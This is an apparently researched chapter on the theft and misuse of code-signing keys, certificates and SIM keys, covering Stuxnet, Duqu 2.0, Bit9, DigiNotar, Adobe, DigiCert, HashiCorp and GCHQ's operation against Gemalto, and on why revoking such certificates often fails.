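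Nobody has publicly established how the keys got out of the four Taiwanese firms. Realtek and JMicron both had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park, so Symantec suggested that someone might have physically entered both companies and stolen the keys. Kaspersky's researchers thought the shared location could point to an insider. In Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, they also considered whether a common criminal program such as Zeus had collected the keys from infected computers and the thieves had then sold them. Bureau also thought the keys might have been bought from whoever stole them. F-Secure analysts had speculated about a remote break-in, like those in Operation Aurora, to the systems where Realtek kept its source code.

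The later cases make some of these explanations less likely. C-Media is in Taipei and Foxconn's headquarters are about 40 miles from Hsinchu, although Foxconn also has a branch there, so a single burglar or insider would have had to travel well beyond Hsinchu. The attackers also seem unlikely to have bought the keys on an open criminal market, because Kaspersky found no other malware with the same signatures. Kaspersky preferred the theory that the attackers had hacked the manufacturers, and had seen infections at hardware makers in the Asia-Pacific region in 2014 and 2015. That seems to be the best available explanation, but Kaspersky said it had no confirmation that any of the four had been breached. Threatpost's *Duqu 2.0 Attackers Used Stolen Foxconn Certificate, Signed Driver* reported that Kaspersky's researchers did not believe Foxconn had been compromised.

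Raiu suggested that the attackers chose Taiwanese companies because they wanted investigators to suspect China. The Duqu 2.0 driver supports this, since its secret keywords included "ugly.gorilla". UglyGorilla was the user name of a Chinese military hacker whom the American security firm Mandiant had exposed in 2013. A simpler possible explanation is that many Taiwanese companies make drivers used on computers around the world.

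### Bit9

The theft from Bit9, an American security firm, is closer to the theft from RSA, because the thieves wanted the key for use against the firm's own customers. Bit9's product blocked every program except those on an approved list, whereas most antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as bad. Its customers included the US government and at least 30 of the Fortune 100. The key was a master secret for those customers because the software trusted Bit9 by default. A computer that enforced the list would, according to Krebs on Security (2013), "blindly trust and run anything signed by Bit9".

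The intruders got in through a public web server in July 2012 using SQL injection, which sends unauthorized commands to a database through a website. That same month, an employee had started a virtual machine, a simulated computer, containing an old signing certificate that Bit9 had not actively used since January. The company had also failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers. Dark Reading's *Bit9 Breach Boosts Calls For Attack Intel-Sharing Among Targeted Security Vendors* quotes Bit9's chief executive admitting that the company had not followed the advice it gave customers.

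Softpedia's *Bit9 Says Its Systems Had Been Compromised Since July 2012* reports that the attackers signed 32 files, including versions of two backdoors called HomeUNIX and HiKit. iTnews' *Bit9 hacked five months before detection* gives the total as 33, with signing dates of 13 and 25 July for two of them. The malware reached three customers, whom Bit9 refused to name. Krebs on Security reported that attackers had used the malware against American defence contractors in 2012.

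Bit9 learned of this on 29 January 2013, more than six months after the first signature, when an outside party that was not a customer alerted it. The company said it had missed the intrusion because the virtual machine was switched off from late July to December. That may explain why nobody found the intruders' traces on the machine, but not why Bit9 failed to notice for half a year that files it had never made were circulating with its signature. A software publisher has no automatic way to learn this, because the computer that checks a signature doesn't report back to the signer. Bit9 revoked the certificate and got a new one.

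Symantec later attributed the break-in to Hidden Lynx, a group of hackers for hire that it believed was based in China. This is one security company's judgment, and it does not identify a client or a government agency.

### Other groups with stolen certificates

Other groups linked to China have used stolen signing keys for years. In 2013 Kaspersky described a group called Winnti, which broke into video-game companies and stole their certificates. Some of these later turned up in attacks on Tibetan and Uyghur activists, so the thieves had evidently shared or sold them. APT41, whose activity overlaps with Winnti's, combined espionage with theft for its members' own profit, and also signed malware with game companies' certificates. In 2020 American prosecutors charged several Chinese nationals over APT41's intrusions and listed code-signing certificates among the stolen items. These groups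 used stolen keys routinely, whereas the Duqu attackers seem to have used each key for a single operation.

Stolen Taiwanese keys turned up again in 2018, when ESET found two families of malware signed with keys from D-Link, which makes network equipment, and Changing Information Technology, a security company. One was a backdoor called PLEAD, and the other collected passwords from web browsers. Grooten (2018) notes in *Malware authors' continued use of stolen certificates isn't all bad news* that both belonged to BlackTech, an espionage group that concentrates on Taiwan. Unlike in the Stuxnet case, the keys came from firms in the country under attack.

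### How common the thefts are

These cases came to light because security companies investigated them closely, so they are weak evidence of how often keys are stolen. *Certified Malware* was the first systematic attempt to find out. Kim and colleagues started from antivirus reports on about 70 million files, which Symantec had collected from its customers' computers. About a million of the files appeared to carry signatures. The researchers removed adware and files they couldn't examine fully, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products agreed. Of the remaining 325 samples, 189 had signatures that were valid or had been valid until the certificate expired or was revoked. The other 136 had malformed signatures, most of them copied from another program.

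The 189 samples came from 111 certificates. To identify the stolen ones, the researchers checked what else each certificate had signed. The owner of a stolen key goes on signing ordinary software with it, while someone who tricks a certificate authority into issuing a certificate has little reason to sign anything harmless. By this test, 72 of the certificates had probably been compromised, and 27 had been issued to impostors or shell companies. In three further cases, the attackers had infected the developers' computers, so they did not need the key.

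The researchers wrote to 23 of the publishers and heard back from eight. Five had not known about the abuse. One said that all its developers had access to the machines where it kept its keys. Two insisted the antivirus programs were wrong, but the researchers did not accept this.

The count of 72 is conservative because the definition of malware was strict. Lowering the threshold from 20 antivirus products to five raised the number of malware samples from 325 to 1,136. The researchers also couldn't identify a certificate as stolen unless they found harmless programs signed with it. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but it shows that Stuxnet was not a rare case. The oldest signed malware in the collection dated from 2003.

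Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. They revoked stolen certificates least often, about 15% of them, compared with 41% of those issued to impostors, probably because revoking a stolen certificate also harms its legitimate owner. The researchers estimated that 80% of the abused certificates would still be unrevoked more than five and a half years after they were first used to sign malware.

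A follow-up study, *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), measured how long revocation took in the cases where it happened. On average, revocation came 171 days after the malware appeared, although industry rules generally allow seven days from the first report. The Realtek certificate was about typical, at 172 days from signature to revocation.

A much larger study suggests that little has improved. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious files and found 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that had been used to sign malware. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of these certificates, compared with 24% in 2017, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because the new study counts a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus products flag it. The researchers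 could attribute 284 certificates to stolen keys. The true number is probably far higher, because they relied mainly on the authorities' stated reasons for revocation, and the authorities usually don't give any.

### Why revocation fails

Even a prompt certificate authority has to choose the date from which a revocation takes effect, and software timestamped before that date stays valid. Suppose a company signs software throughout 2011, and a thief signs malware with the same key in March. If the authority revokes the certificate from June, the malware stays valid. If it revokes from January, it invalidates the malware but also everything the company signed that year. The right date is the day the thief first used the key, which nobody may know. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of the revocations they could check, the authority had picked too late a date, so some of the malware stayed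 valid.

Some certificates can't be revoked. An authority publishes its revocations in a list, which it signs to prevent forgery. Windows accepts the list only if it is signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the stolen one. When an intermediate certificate expires, a European standard requires the authority to destroy its private key as a precaution against theft. After that, nobody can produce a revocation that Windows will accept, while timestamped malware remains valid forever. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". About 39% of the abused and unrevoked certificates in their data met the conditions. One of them had been used to sign a tool of APT27, another espionage group. Windows now blocks that file, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes.

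The Windows kernel long ignored revocations altogether. The Avast researchers tested this with DirtyMoe, malware whose driver is signed with a revoked certificate. They manually loaded the relevant revocation list into Windows, so that the computer did not need a network to check it, and restarted the machine. The driver still ran. One of DirtyMoe's certificates had belonged to a Shanghai software company, and Verisign had revoked it in April 2011, less than a month after it became valid. Over the eight years to 2021, Avast found about 10,500 cases of files with that company's signature, and the number was rising.

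Microsoft has gradually taken control of driver signing from hardware makers. From 2016, Windows 10 required new drivers to have Microsoft's signature, except those signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate, new signature* describes how attackers exploited this exception by forging the date of a signature. An old stolen key could therefore remain useful for years after the rule changed.

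In March 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) announced that Microsoft would stop trusting drivers from the old scheme, except those on an approved list. The change arrived with the April update. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, each computer starts in a trial mode that records forbidden drivers but still loads them. The trial ends after 100 hours of use and three restarts, but the count returns to zero whenever a forbidden driver loads. A computer that regularly uses a forbidden driver may therefore never start blocking such drivers, and the same would apply if the driver were malicious and already on the computer. Microsoft's signature does not guarantee safety either, since attackers have obtained it for malicious drivers without stealing a key.

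### Is a stolen certificate partly good news?

Grooten argues that it is. Once defenders discover a theft, they can search for everything with that signature and find malware they would otherwise have missed. He compares stolen code-signing keys with stolen keys that mail servers use to sign email. A spammer who steals one gains only a brief advantage, because mail systems soon detect the abuse and become more likely to block anything the key has signed.

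Duqu 2.0 best supports his view, because the Foxconn signature led Kaspersky straight to a driver designed to be nearly invisible. The attackers never used a certificate twice, which suggests that they understood the risk. Raiu, however, took this as a sign that they had a stockpile, in which case losing one certificate would not have hurt them much.

The argument depends on somebody noticing, which takes longer with stolen keys. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with stolen keys took an average of 66 days to appear on VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus products, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates obtained in another company's name. A signature is also a much better clue when the certificate is rare. Foxconn had used its certificate for a few drivers, so a search for it turned up almost no harmless files, whereas a search for Realtek's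 would have turned up drivers on a large share of the world's PCs. In the 2026 data, 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft, so defenders usually can't just block everything that carries the signature.

The comparison with email also fails for ordinary users. Mail systems detect a misused key quickly and automatically, while the Windows kernel went on accepting certificates that their issuers had revoked a decade earlier. Grooten is right about an investigator who already knows which certificate to look for, but most people whose computers trusted those signatures did not know. Much of the work that follows the exposure of a stolen key falls on its owner, who has to replace the certificate and may have to re-sign years of legitimate software.

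## Signatures obtained without taking the key: DigiNotar, Adobe and later cases

After thefts like the one from Bit9, the usual advice is to keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), where they are very hard to copy. However, an intruder who can send requests to the module may not need a copy of the key to obtain signatures.

### Copying a key and misusing its system

In a typical arrangement, a computer on the owner's network sends the module the fingerprint of a file and gets back a signature. The module can check that the request comes from an authorised computer or account, but not whether the file is a software update or malware, or whether an employee or an intruder sent it. In the earlier example with small numbers, an intruder who never learns the private exponent, 7, can still submit 6 as the fingerprint and receive 30, a valid signature.

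A thief who copies a signing key can use it on his own computer, unseen by the owner, for as long as anyone trusts the key. An intruder who misuses the module that holds the key has to go through the owner's systems for each signature, so the owner can record the requests and stop them by shutting him out. The signatures he has already obtained stay valid until somebody revokes them.

An intruder in a certificate authority's network may need only one fraudulent certificate. If the authority's system certifies the intruder's own key pair as Google's, for example, the intruder can impersonate Google from anywhere, without further access to the authority's network, until the certificate expires or browsers reject it.

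### How the intruder reached DigiNotar's keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services such as vehicle registration. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the 2011 break-in, first for the company and then for the Dutch government. Its final report is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

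The certificate servers and their HSM were in a room that required an electronic card, a hand scan and a PIN to enter, but the intruder came in over the network. On 17 June 2011 he broke into two public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. On one of them he found the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall, whose 156 rules included many exceptions, let him connect to it. By 1 July he had reached the certificate servers. They had no direct connection to the internet, so he relayed his traffic through machines he already controlled, using a port normally used for encrypted web browsing. He could then control the servers' desktops remotely with administrator rights.

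The HSM did not stop the intruder, because some of its keys were already active. An employee activated a key by inserting a smartcard and typing a PIN, and the certificate software could then have requests signed automatically. Several of DigiNotar's certificate authorities published revocation lists automatically, and because each list needs a signature, their keys were always active. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse of only one authority, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. Its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

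The intruder needed about a week to learn the software, and crashed part of it on his first night of experiments. On 10 July he obtained his first false certificate, which covered all of Google's sites, and by midnight he had 283. He obtained 124 more on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July, bringing the known total to 531. DigiNotar said the 20 July batch only duplicated the previous one and that it had kept those duplicates from getting out. The names on the certificates included Facebook, Skype, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad.

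The true number of fraudulent certificates is unknown. The servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could alter them, and he had deleted records from the certificate database. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The HSM's own log might have shown the full number, but the module lost its log whenever someone switched the power off, and nothing useful remained when Fox-IT arrived. The manufacturer recommended storing the log on a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

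DigiNotar discovered the false certificates itself on 19 July. Staff had repaired a broken daily test that compared the certificates issued with the company's office records, and the test showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. It did not promptly tell customers or the government, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised this failure in *Operation Black Tulip*.

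DigiNotar had also missed a Google certificate when revoking certificates. An authority revokes a certificate by its serial number, but DigiNotar's software did not log serial numbers. The number for this certificate survived only in a database file that had disappeared from the server, and investigators later recovered the file.

### The Google certificate in Iran

The last trace of the intruder in DigiNotar's network dates from 24 July. Large-scale use of the Google certificate began on 4 August, so shutting him out of the network did not prevent it.

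The attackers redirected people trying to reach Google to a server of their own, which presented the false certificate. Most browsers accepted it. The attackers could then read passwords and email, or copy the small files that keep a user logged in. With access to someone's mailbox, they could also reset that person's Facebook and Twitter passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attackers had most likely redirected people by sending a flood of forged answers to Iranian name servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses.

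Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for serial numbers it had no record of, as the standard prescribed, and did so 654,313 times for this certificate. The server's log therefore became the best record of the victims. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the others consisted mainly of proxies and similar relays that people in Iran could have been using. The number of people affected is uncertain because several users can share an address, one user can have several, and some old browsers never made the check.

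Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August an Iranian user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, seven weeks after issuing it.

### The collapse of the company

Industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke all certificates from the affected authorities, not just the 531 known to be false. The intruder might have made others that looked the same as genuine ones, with the same serial numbers and with dates from before the break-in, and nobody could tell the real certificates from the false.

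On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and had its own director take over operations. Most of the browser makers that still accepted the company's certificates then rejected them. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. RSA had kept growing after the theft of its seeds, partly because leaving would have been expensive for its customers. DigiNotar's customers had little choice but to leave, because a website certificate is almost useless once browsers reject it.

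The Dutch state could not replace all its DigiNotar certificates at once. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some after November, with extra precautions.

### The intruder and the Iranian government

The evidence that the intruder was in Iran is fairly good. He normally hid behind other computers, but once, for a few seconds, he connected directly and exposed the address of a home internet connection in Iran. Someone later used the same address to test a false certificate for Yahoo. The intruder also left a boast in a script on one of the servers, including a Persian phrase that had appeared after a March 2011 break-in at Comodo, another certificate authority.

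A person calling himself ComodoHacker claimed both attacks. In a message quoted by SecurityWeek, he said he had acted to punish the Dutch government over the killing of 8,000 Muslims and had chosen the anniversary of the killings. He was evidently referring to the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995. The first false certificates date from the day before that anniversary, but the intruder had already been in the network for three weeks. He also signed a copy of the Windows calculator with the Google certificate used in the attack, which is better evidence for his claim. Signing it required the certificate's private key, so he was either the intruder or someone with access to the intruder's files.

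This does not prove that he or the government carried out the interception. Whoever ran the false Google server also needed the private key, but could have received it from him. An intelligence service would have much more use for the email of hundreds of thousands of Iranians than a lone hacker would. But the technical evidence does not point clearly to the state. An agency that controlled the national network could have intercepted the traffic directly or changed the records on a high-level name server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the repeated sudden drops in traffic fitted neither method well, and they named no government. State involvement seems likely, mainly because of who the victims were, but nobody has published proof of it.

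### Adobe's build server

Adobe's case is simpler because the intruders wanted signatures on ordinary files. In September 2012 the company received two malicious programs that carried its own valid signature. According to the statement copied in *Speaking of Code Signing* (Walton, 2012), Adobe shut down its signing system as soon as it had verified them, and traced the signatures to a build server, a computer that turns source code into finished software. The server had access to the signing system because it routinely needed signatures, and intruders had taken control of it and submitted their own files.

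*Adobe Digital Certificate Ends Up Signing Malware* (Botezatu, 2012) reported Adobe's position that nobody had stolen the certificate. The evidence that its key was in a hardware security module (HSM) is second-hand, from a forwarded mailing-list post titled *Adobe code-signing cert compromised from an HSM* (Fisher, 2012). That title wrongly suggests that the key came out of the module.

One of the programs, pwdump, extracts passwords from Windows. The other, myGeeksmail, is a malicious add-on for web servers, according to InternetNews' *Adobe Clamps Down on Code Signing Security*. Adobe had seen the signed versions from only one source. The antivirus firm F-Secure reported in *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012) that it found none among its customers. The intruders may have wanted the signatures for a few chosen targets, but nobody has identified any such targets.

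Adobe announced the misuse on 27 September and had the certificate revoked on 4 October for everything signed after 10 July, as The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) reported. The 10 July cutoff is presumably just before the first malicious signature. The revocation also covered about twelve weeks of Adobe's genuine software, and in the week before it the company published replacements signed with a new certificate. Adobe told Computerwoche that the build server had not met its security standards and that the process for granting access to the signing system had failed to catch this.

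Adobe did not name an attacker. According to Otava's *Adobe APT Certificate Attack* (2012), Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, compared the methods to those of an "advanced persistent threat", a term often used for state-backed groups. This comparison is not evidence that a state employed the intruders.

### The hardware rule and DigiCert's support desk

Since 1 June 2023, industry rules have required the private keys of new code-signing certificates to be kept in certified hardware. According to a guidance page from DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, the hardware must meet FIPS 140 Level 2, Common Criteria EAL 4+ or an equivalent security standard. Extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the authority checks the buyer more thoroughly, already had such a rule. The change makes it much harder to steal keys from developers' hard disks. It is less effective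 against someone who obtains a certificate in another company's name, because that person can use their own hardware.

This happened to DigiCert's customers in April 2026. On 2 April someone contacted its support chat and sent what looked like a customer's screenshot. The file was a Windows screensaver, a type of program that can contain malware. DigiCert's incident report says its defences blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. Staff found and contained that infection the next day. VPNCentral's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates* reports that the attackers infected a second analyst's computer on 4 April, and that the first investigation missed it because the computer did not have the company's security software.

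Support analysts could open customers' accounts and see the initialization codes for certificates on order. SecurityWeek quoted DigiCert as saying that such a code, combined with an approved order, was "sufficient to obtain the resulting certificate". The attackers therefore did not need a customer's existing key or DigiCert's own. DigiCert had checked real companies and then issued EV certificates in their names to criminals. DigiCert has not said publicly what hardware the attackers used, but the method did not require them to break the 2023 rule.

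By 17 April DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates, of which it explicitly linked 27 to the attackers, including 11 that outsiders had reported. It revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering it and backdated the revocation to the day of issue, as SANS reported. Backdating was probably easier than it had been for Realtek or Adobe, because the rightful customers are unlikely to have signed anything with certificates that had gone to someone else.

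heise online's *After malware attack* linked the theft to the group behind Zhong Stealer, a password-stealing program. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, attributes it to GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese criminal group that often attacks financial firms in the Asia-Pacific region. No state is implicated. Researchers have counted at least 75 certificates used to sign the group's malware since 2024, so the group had other sources of certificates before DigiCert.

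### HashiCorp's build system

HashiCorp makes Terraform, which companies use to set up their cloud systems, and Vault, which stores their passwords and keys. On 5 December 2026, attackers used two of HashiCorp's automated accounts to add malicious code to 12 of its software projects on GitHub, a site for storing and building software. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) reconstructs the attack from GitHub's public logs.

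The accounts had permission to create a branch, a separate copy of a project where programmers try out changes. When someone adds code to a branch, GitHub can run it automatically, and HashiCorp's setup gave that code access to the project's stored passwords. In the Vault project, the attackers added a job called "docs-check", which sent eight secrets to their server and always reported success. They used the account to delete the branch two minutes later. HashiCorp never accepted any of the code into its products, but the theft didn't require that. When some of their network connections failed, the attackers packed secrets into downloadable files or printed them in the job's log.

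The secrets appear to include HashiCorp's release keys and the credentials for Signore, its signing service, according to Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*. The term "release keys" could mean signing keys or only passwords for publishing software. The Signore credentials are less ambiguous. A signing service can keep its key in hardware and still sign for anyone who presents the right password, which a thief can copy. If the service accepts requests from outside the company's network, the thief can keep using it after the company has removed him from the build system.

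Otto (2026) reports in *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems* that HashiCorp's internal store of secrets refused connections from GitHub's computers and that Amazon rejected attempts to use HashiCorp's cloud accounts. *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), HashiCorp's bulletin of 7 December, says the company detected the activity on the day it happened and has found no evidence of tampering with published releases. HashiCorp restricted new releases while it replaced the affected credentials, and advised customers to pause automatic upgrades. Aikido's researchers warn that until the credentials are replaced, a valid signature alone will not prove that HashiCorp software is genuine. They told Otto that they could not yet say who was responsible, and no public evidence implicates a state.

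### What hardware storage buys

The main benefit to the owner when a thief has not taken the key is that the misuse can be ended without replacing it. Every computer that trusts a copied key has to stop trusting it, which can take a long time, as with the Windows kernel. If the thief has only gained access to the signing system, the owner can remove him and change the passwords within days, and customers need not do anything about future signatures. The owner must still rely on revocation, with all its weaknesses, to protect customers from the false signatures the thief has already obtained.

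A reliable record of what the system signed also limits the damage. Adobe could identify when its signatures became suspect and replace twelve weeks of software. DigiNotar had no trustworthy record and had to abandon every certificate the affected authorities had issued. Both firms reportedly kept their keys in hardware security modules, so the modules alone do not explain why Adobe survived and DigiNotar did not. DigiNotar was also in a worse position because its business was vouching for other people's keys, while most of Adobe's customers wanted its software and could install a new version.

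## The British and American operation against the SIM maker Gemalto

A SIM card's manufacturer writes a secret key into the card and has to send the phone company a copy, so the key can't stay inside one hardware module as a signing key can. In February 2015, the American news site The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden showing that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had been collecting these copies on their way to phone companies. With support from the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ had also hacked Gemalto, the world's largest SIM manufacturer, which made about two billion cards a year for some 450 operators.

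### How the key in a SIM protects a call

The SIM key, a 128-bit number called the Ki, lets a phone log in to the network and is also the starting point for encrypting calls. *NSA and GCHQ stealing SIM card keys* (2015), a post on the blog Electrospaces, describes the steps for 3G networks. The network sends a random number as a login challenge, which the SIM also combines with the Ki to calculate an encryption key. The network does the same calculation, so both sides have the key without having sent it. After a while they replace it by starting again with a new random number.

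The random number travels over the air unencrypted, but nobody can calculate the encryption key from it without the Ki. An eavesdropper with an antenna can record the random number along with the encrypted call. If he obtains the Ki a year later, he can repeat the SIM's calculation and decrypt every call he recorded from that phone, without transmitting anything. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that this was "like a time machine", since an agency could listen to calls that someone made before becoming a target.

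The Ki is useful only to someone near enough to pick up the radio signal. The encryption ends when the call reaches the phone company's network, so an agency that taps the company's cables doesn't need the key. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said spies could also get around the weak encryption of 2G networks without keys, but keys would be essential for 3G and 4G. Spies could instead jam the newer networks so that phones fell back to 2G and connected to a fake tower, but the target country's security services might detect that.

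### Collecting keys in transit

Phone companies buy SIM cards in bulk with the keys already in them. According to The Intercept, one Gemalto shipment from Mexico to Deutsche Telekom contained 450,000 cards. The keys for that many cards take up about 7 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. GCHQ's internal report *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (27 April 2010) says that companies often sent keys by email or file transfer, using encryption that GCHQ could break or occasionally no encryption.

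GCHQ was already intercepting the communications of selected people at phone companies and their suppliers. To find keys, analysts searched the intercepted messages for "Ki" close to "IMSI", the number that identifies a SIM to the network. Of several thousand results, perhaps a few hundred would contain something useful. In early 2010 GCHQ tested a program that searched the messages and extracted the keys automatically.

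GCHQ ran its collection of SIM keys on six periods of about two weeks each, from 30 December 2009 to 25 March 2010. Its results table lists 7,802, 8,960, 1,809, 2,348, 84,937 and 473 keys matched to particular SIMs, or 106,329 in total. A single Somali operator accounted for 84,874 of them. GCHQ had no particular interest in Somali operators, but it shared the keys with the NSA. Most of the others came from two Afghan operators, with smaller numbers from countries including Yemen, Iran, India, Serbia and Iceland. The Intercept reports that GCHQ had 300,000 Somali keys by June.

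These figures cover only one method, and in a comparison test the program missed most of the messages that an analyst had found by hand. GCHQ had far more keys from other sources. The Intercept writes that millions of keys were harvested in those three months, but GCHQ reported that partners had supplied many of the larger batches on request, and that it was hard to tell over what period they had collected them. GCHQ could also use a few known keys to generate much larger batches, which should be possible only if some suppliers had calculated their keys by a predictable method instead of choosing them at random.

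The Intercept also reported that GCHQ had accessed the emails of 130 people in the first two-week period. GCHQ's table counts 130 addresses that appeared in messages containing keys, so the agency may have been intercepting the emails of fewer people.

GCHQ counted 1,719 links between email addresses and messages containing keys. Equipment makers accounted for 743 of these, phone companies for 603, and SIM suppliers for only 38, although GCHQ had expected to find most of the keys in the traffic of SIM suppliers and phone companies. Its analysts thought the SIM suppliers might have started using stronger encryption. The highest-scoring address belonged to someone at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Some of the messages seem to have been routine technical correspondence. One, about an inconsistency in a subscriber database, contained details for 83 customers of MTN Yemen, and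 others dealt with replacement SIMs. Better factory security could not have protected those keys, because engineers elsewhere were emailing them to each other.

The Electrospaces post argues that the main purpose was military. Nobody can predict whose phone a particular SIM card will end up in, so an agency has to collect keys for much of a country before it is likely to have the ones it needs. Collecting on that scale makes most sense in a war zone, where the agency is already recording many calls. The Afghan, Yemeni and Somali keys fit this explanation better than the Icelandic ones, which GCHQ's report describes as unexpected. The Intercept emphasised listening to foreign officials from antennas on embassy roofs, which the same stolen keys could also support.

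### The intrusion at Gemalto

The evidence that GCHQ got into Gemalto's computers comes mainly from one slide. GCHQ's *CNE Access to Core Mobile Networks* says the agency had "successfully implanted several machines" at Gemalto, meaning it had installed malware on them, and believed it had "their entire network". It lists another source, phone companies' authentication servers, which use the companies' copies of the keys.

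GCHQ studied Gemalto's employees to find ways into the company. GCHQ's *DAPINO GAMMA Gemalto Yuaawaa Wiki* (2015), a set of internal notes on Gemalto staff, mentions "good coverage of the Dubai office". It also says that an apparent sales manager in Thailand, whom analysts had seen sending encrypted files, would be "a good place to start" if they became more interested in the area. According to The Intercept, GCHQ also obtained the Facebook passwords of Gemalto employees.

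Another page, GCHQ's *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence Wiki*, lists the aims of a workshop. The staff wanted to get into Gemalto's French headquarters, reach its "core data repositories" and find a route into the centres that write keys onto cards. They also planned to begin targeting Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor. The page says an existing warrant covered the work, so GCHQ evidently thought it had legal authority under British law.

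The Intercept dates these plans to 2011, and a university archive gives the same year for GCHQ's slide. If GCHQ was still looking for a way into the core repositories, it may not yet have had the "entire network". The slide could be later than the plans, or its author could have been exaggerating or referring only to the office network. None of the published documents connects the keys GCHQ counted with the malware at Gemalto. Schneier's *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys* and many headlines therefore went well beyond the evidence.

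### Gemalto's reply

When The Intercept first contacted Gemalto, the company's security team could find no trace of the hack. On 25 February 2015, six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) announced that an operation by the NSA and GCHQ "probably happened". The company had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010 but could not identify the attackers. In the first, in June, someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In the second, in July, someone sent a phone company fake emails from Gemalto addresses, with an attachment that could download malware. Gemalto had also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

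Gemalto said that the intruders had reached only its office networks. It kept the SIM keys on separate networks with no outside connection, so the attacks "could not have resulted in a massive theft". It also said that by 2010 it was delivering keys to customers through a secure transfer system, with rare exceptions.

The company also found details in the documents that did not match its business. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators named, including the Somali one. GCHQ listed Gemalto personalisation centres, where keys are written onto cards, in Japan, Colombia and Italy, but the company had none in those countries at the time. This is good evidence that many of the stolen keys did not come from Gemalto.

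Gemalto's argument about Pakistan is weaker. GCHQ's program had found no keys from two Pakistani operators, and Gemalto said it had used its secure system for deliveries to Pakistan. GCHQ suggested that the operators might have adopted safer methods, but also that it might have been watching the wrong people.

Gemalto said that stolen keys would have exposed only 2G calls. Most operators in the targeted countries still used 2G, and most of their SIMs were prepaid cards that lasted three to six months. A card's short life limits how long a thief can eavesdrop, but he can still decrypt any calls he recorded while the card was in use.

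### The dispute over the investigation

Critics responded the same day in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015). Ronald Prins, co-founder of Fox-IT, said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex system was impossible in the time. Fox-IT had not published its final report on the break-in at DigiNotar, a much smaller company, until the year after it happened. Soghoian said that Gemalto seemed only to have asked its security team which attacks the team had detected over the years. Gemalto's statement partly supports him, since it says the investigation relied in particular on the leaked documents and the past records of its monitoring tools. The 2015 investigation would therefore probably have missed any intruder who had evaded those tools in 2010.

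Gemalto's statement that it had found no breach of its secure networks is credible. The critics had no evidence that anyone had reached those networks, and GCHQ had less reason to try to breach them while it could collect keys from email. Gemalto's claim that a massive theft could not have happened is much stronger, and the company could not have established it in six days of work.

Gemalto argued that someone with stolen 3G or 4G keys could not connect to the network and so could not spy on calls. But an eavesdropper who records radio signals doesn't need to connect. Green called Gemalto's claim flatly incorrect and said that "no encryption mechanism stands up to key theft".

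Gemalto had a better argument available, which was that a thief with only the Ki could not decrypt some calls. Many 3G and 4G SIMs use a second secret value, the OPc, along with the Ki. GSMA's *FS.43 Security Guidelines for User Equipment and UICC Credential Storage* (2019), guidance from the mobile industry's trade body, treats the two together as the subscriber's secret key. Some phone companies also use their own secret algorithms. But the phone company needs the OPc as well as the Ki, so a thief may be able to steal both the same way. Green thought Gemalto was assuming either that nobody could have stolen the additional keys or that GCHQ and the NSA could not work out a secret algorithm.

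GCHQ's report partly supports both sides. It describes the Ki as necessary for decrypting GSM, the 2G standard, and lists UMTS, a 3G standard, among possible future extensions of the program. The keys GCHQ counted in early 2010 were therefore probably mostly for 2G, as Gemalto said. But GCHQ evidently thought it might be able to target 3G too, and its results already included keys from the Icelandic operator Nova 3G.

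### The official response

Gemalto's chief executive, Olivier Piou, said that the company would not sue, because its conclusions were hard to prove in court and legal action against a state was slow and expensive. After the first story, Gemalto's market value had at one point fallen by about half a billion dollars, and it only partly recovered. Australia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation, and members of the Dutch and European parliaments called for further investigations. No prosecution or penalty appears to have followed. GCHQ said only that its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and the NSA declined to comment.

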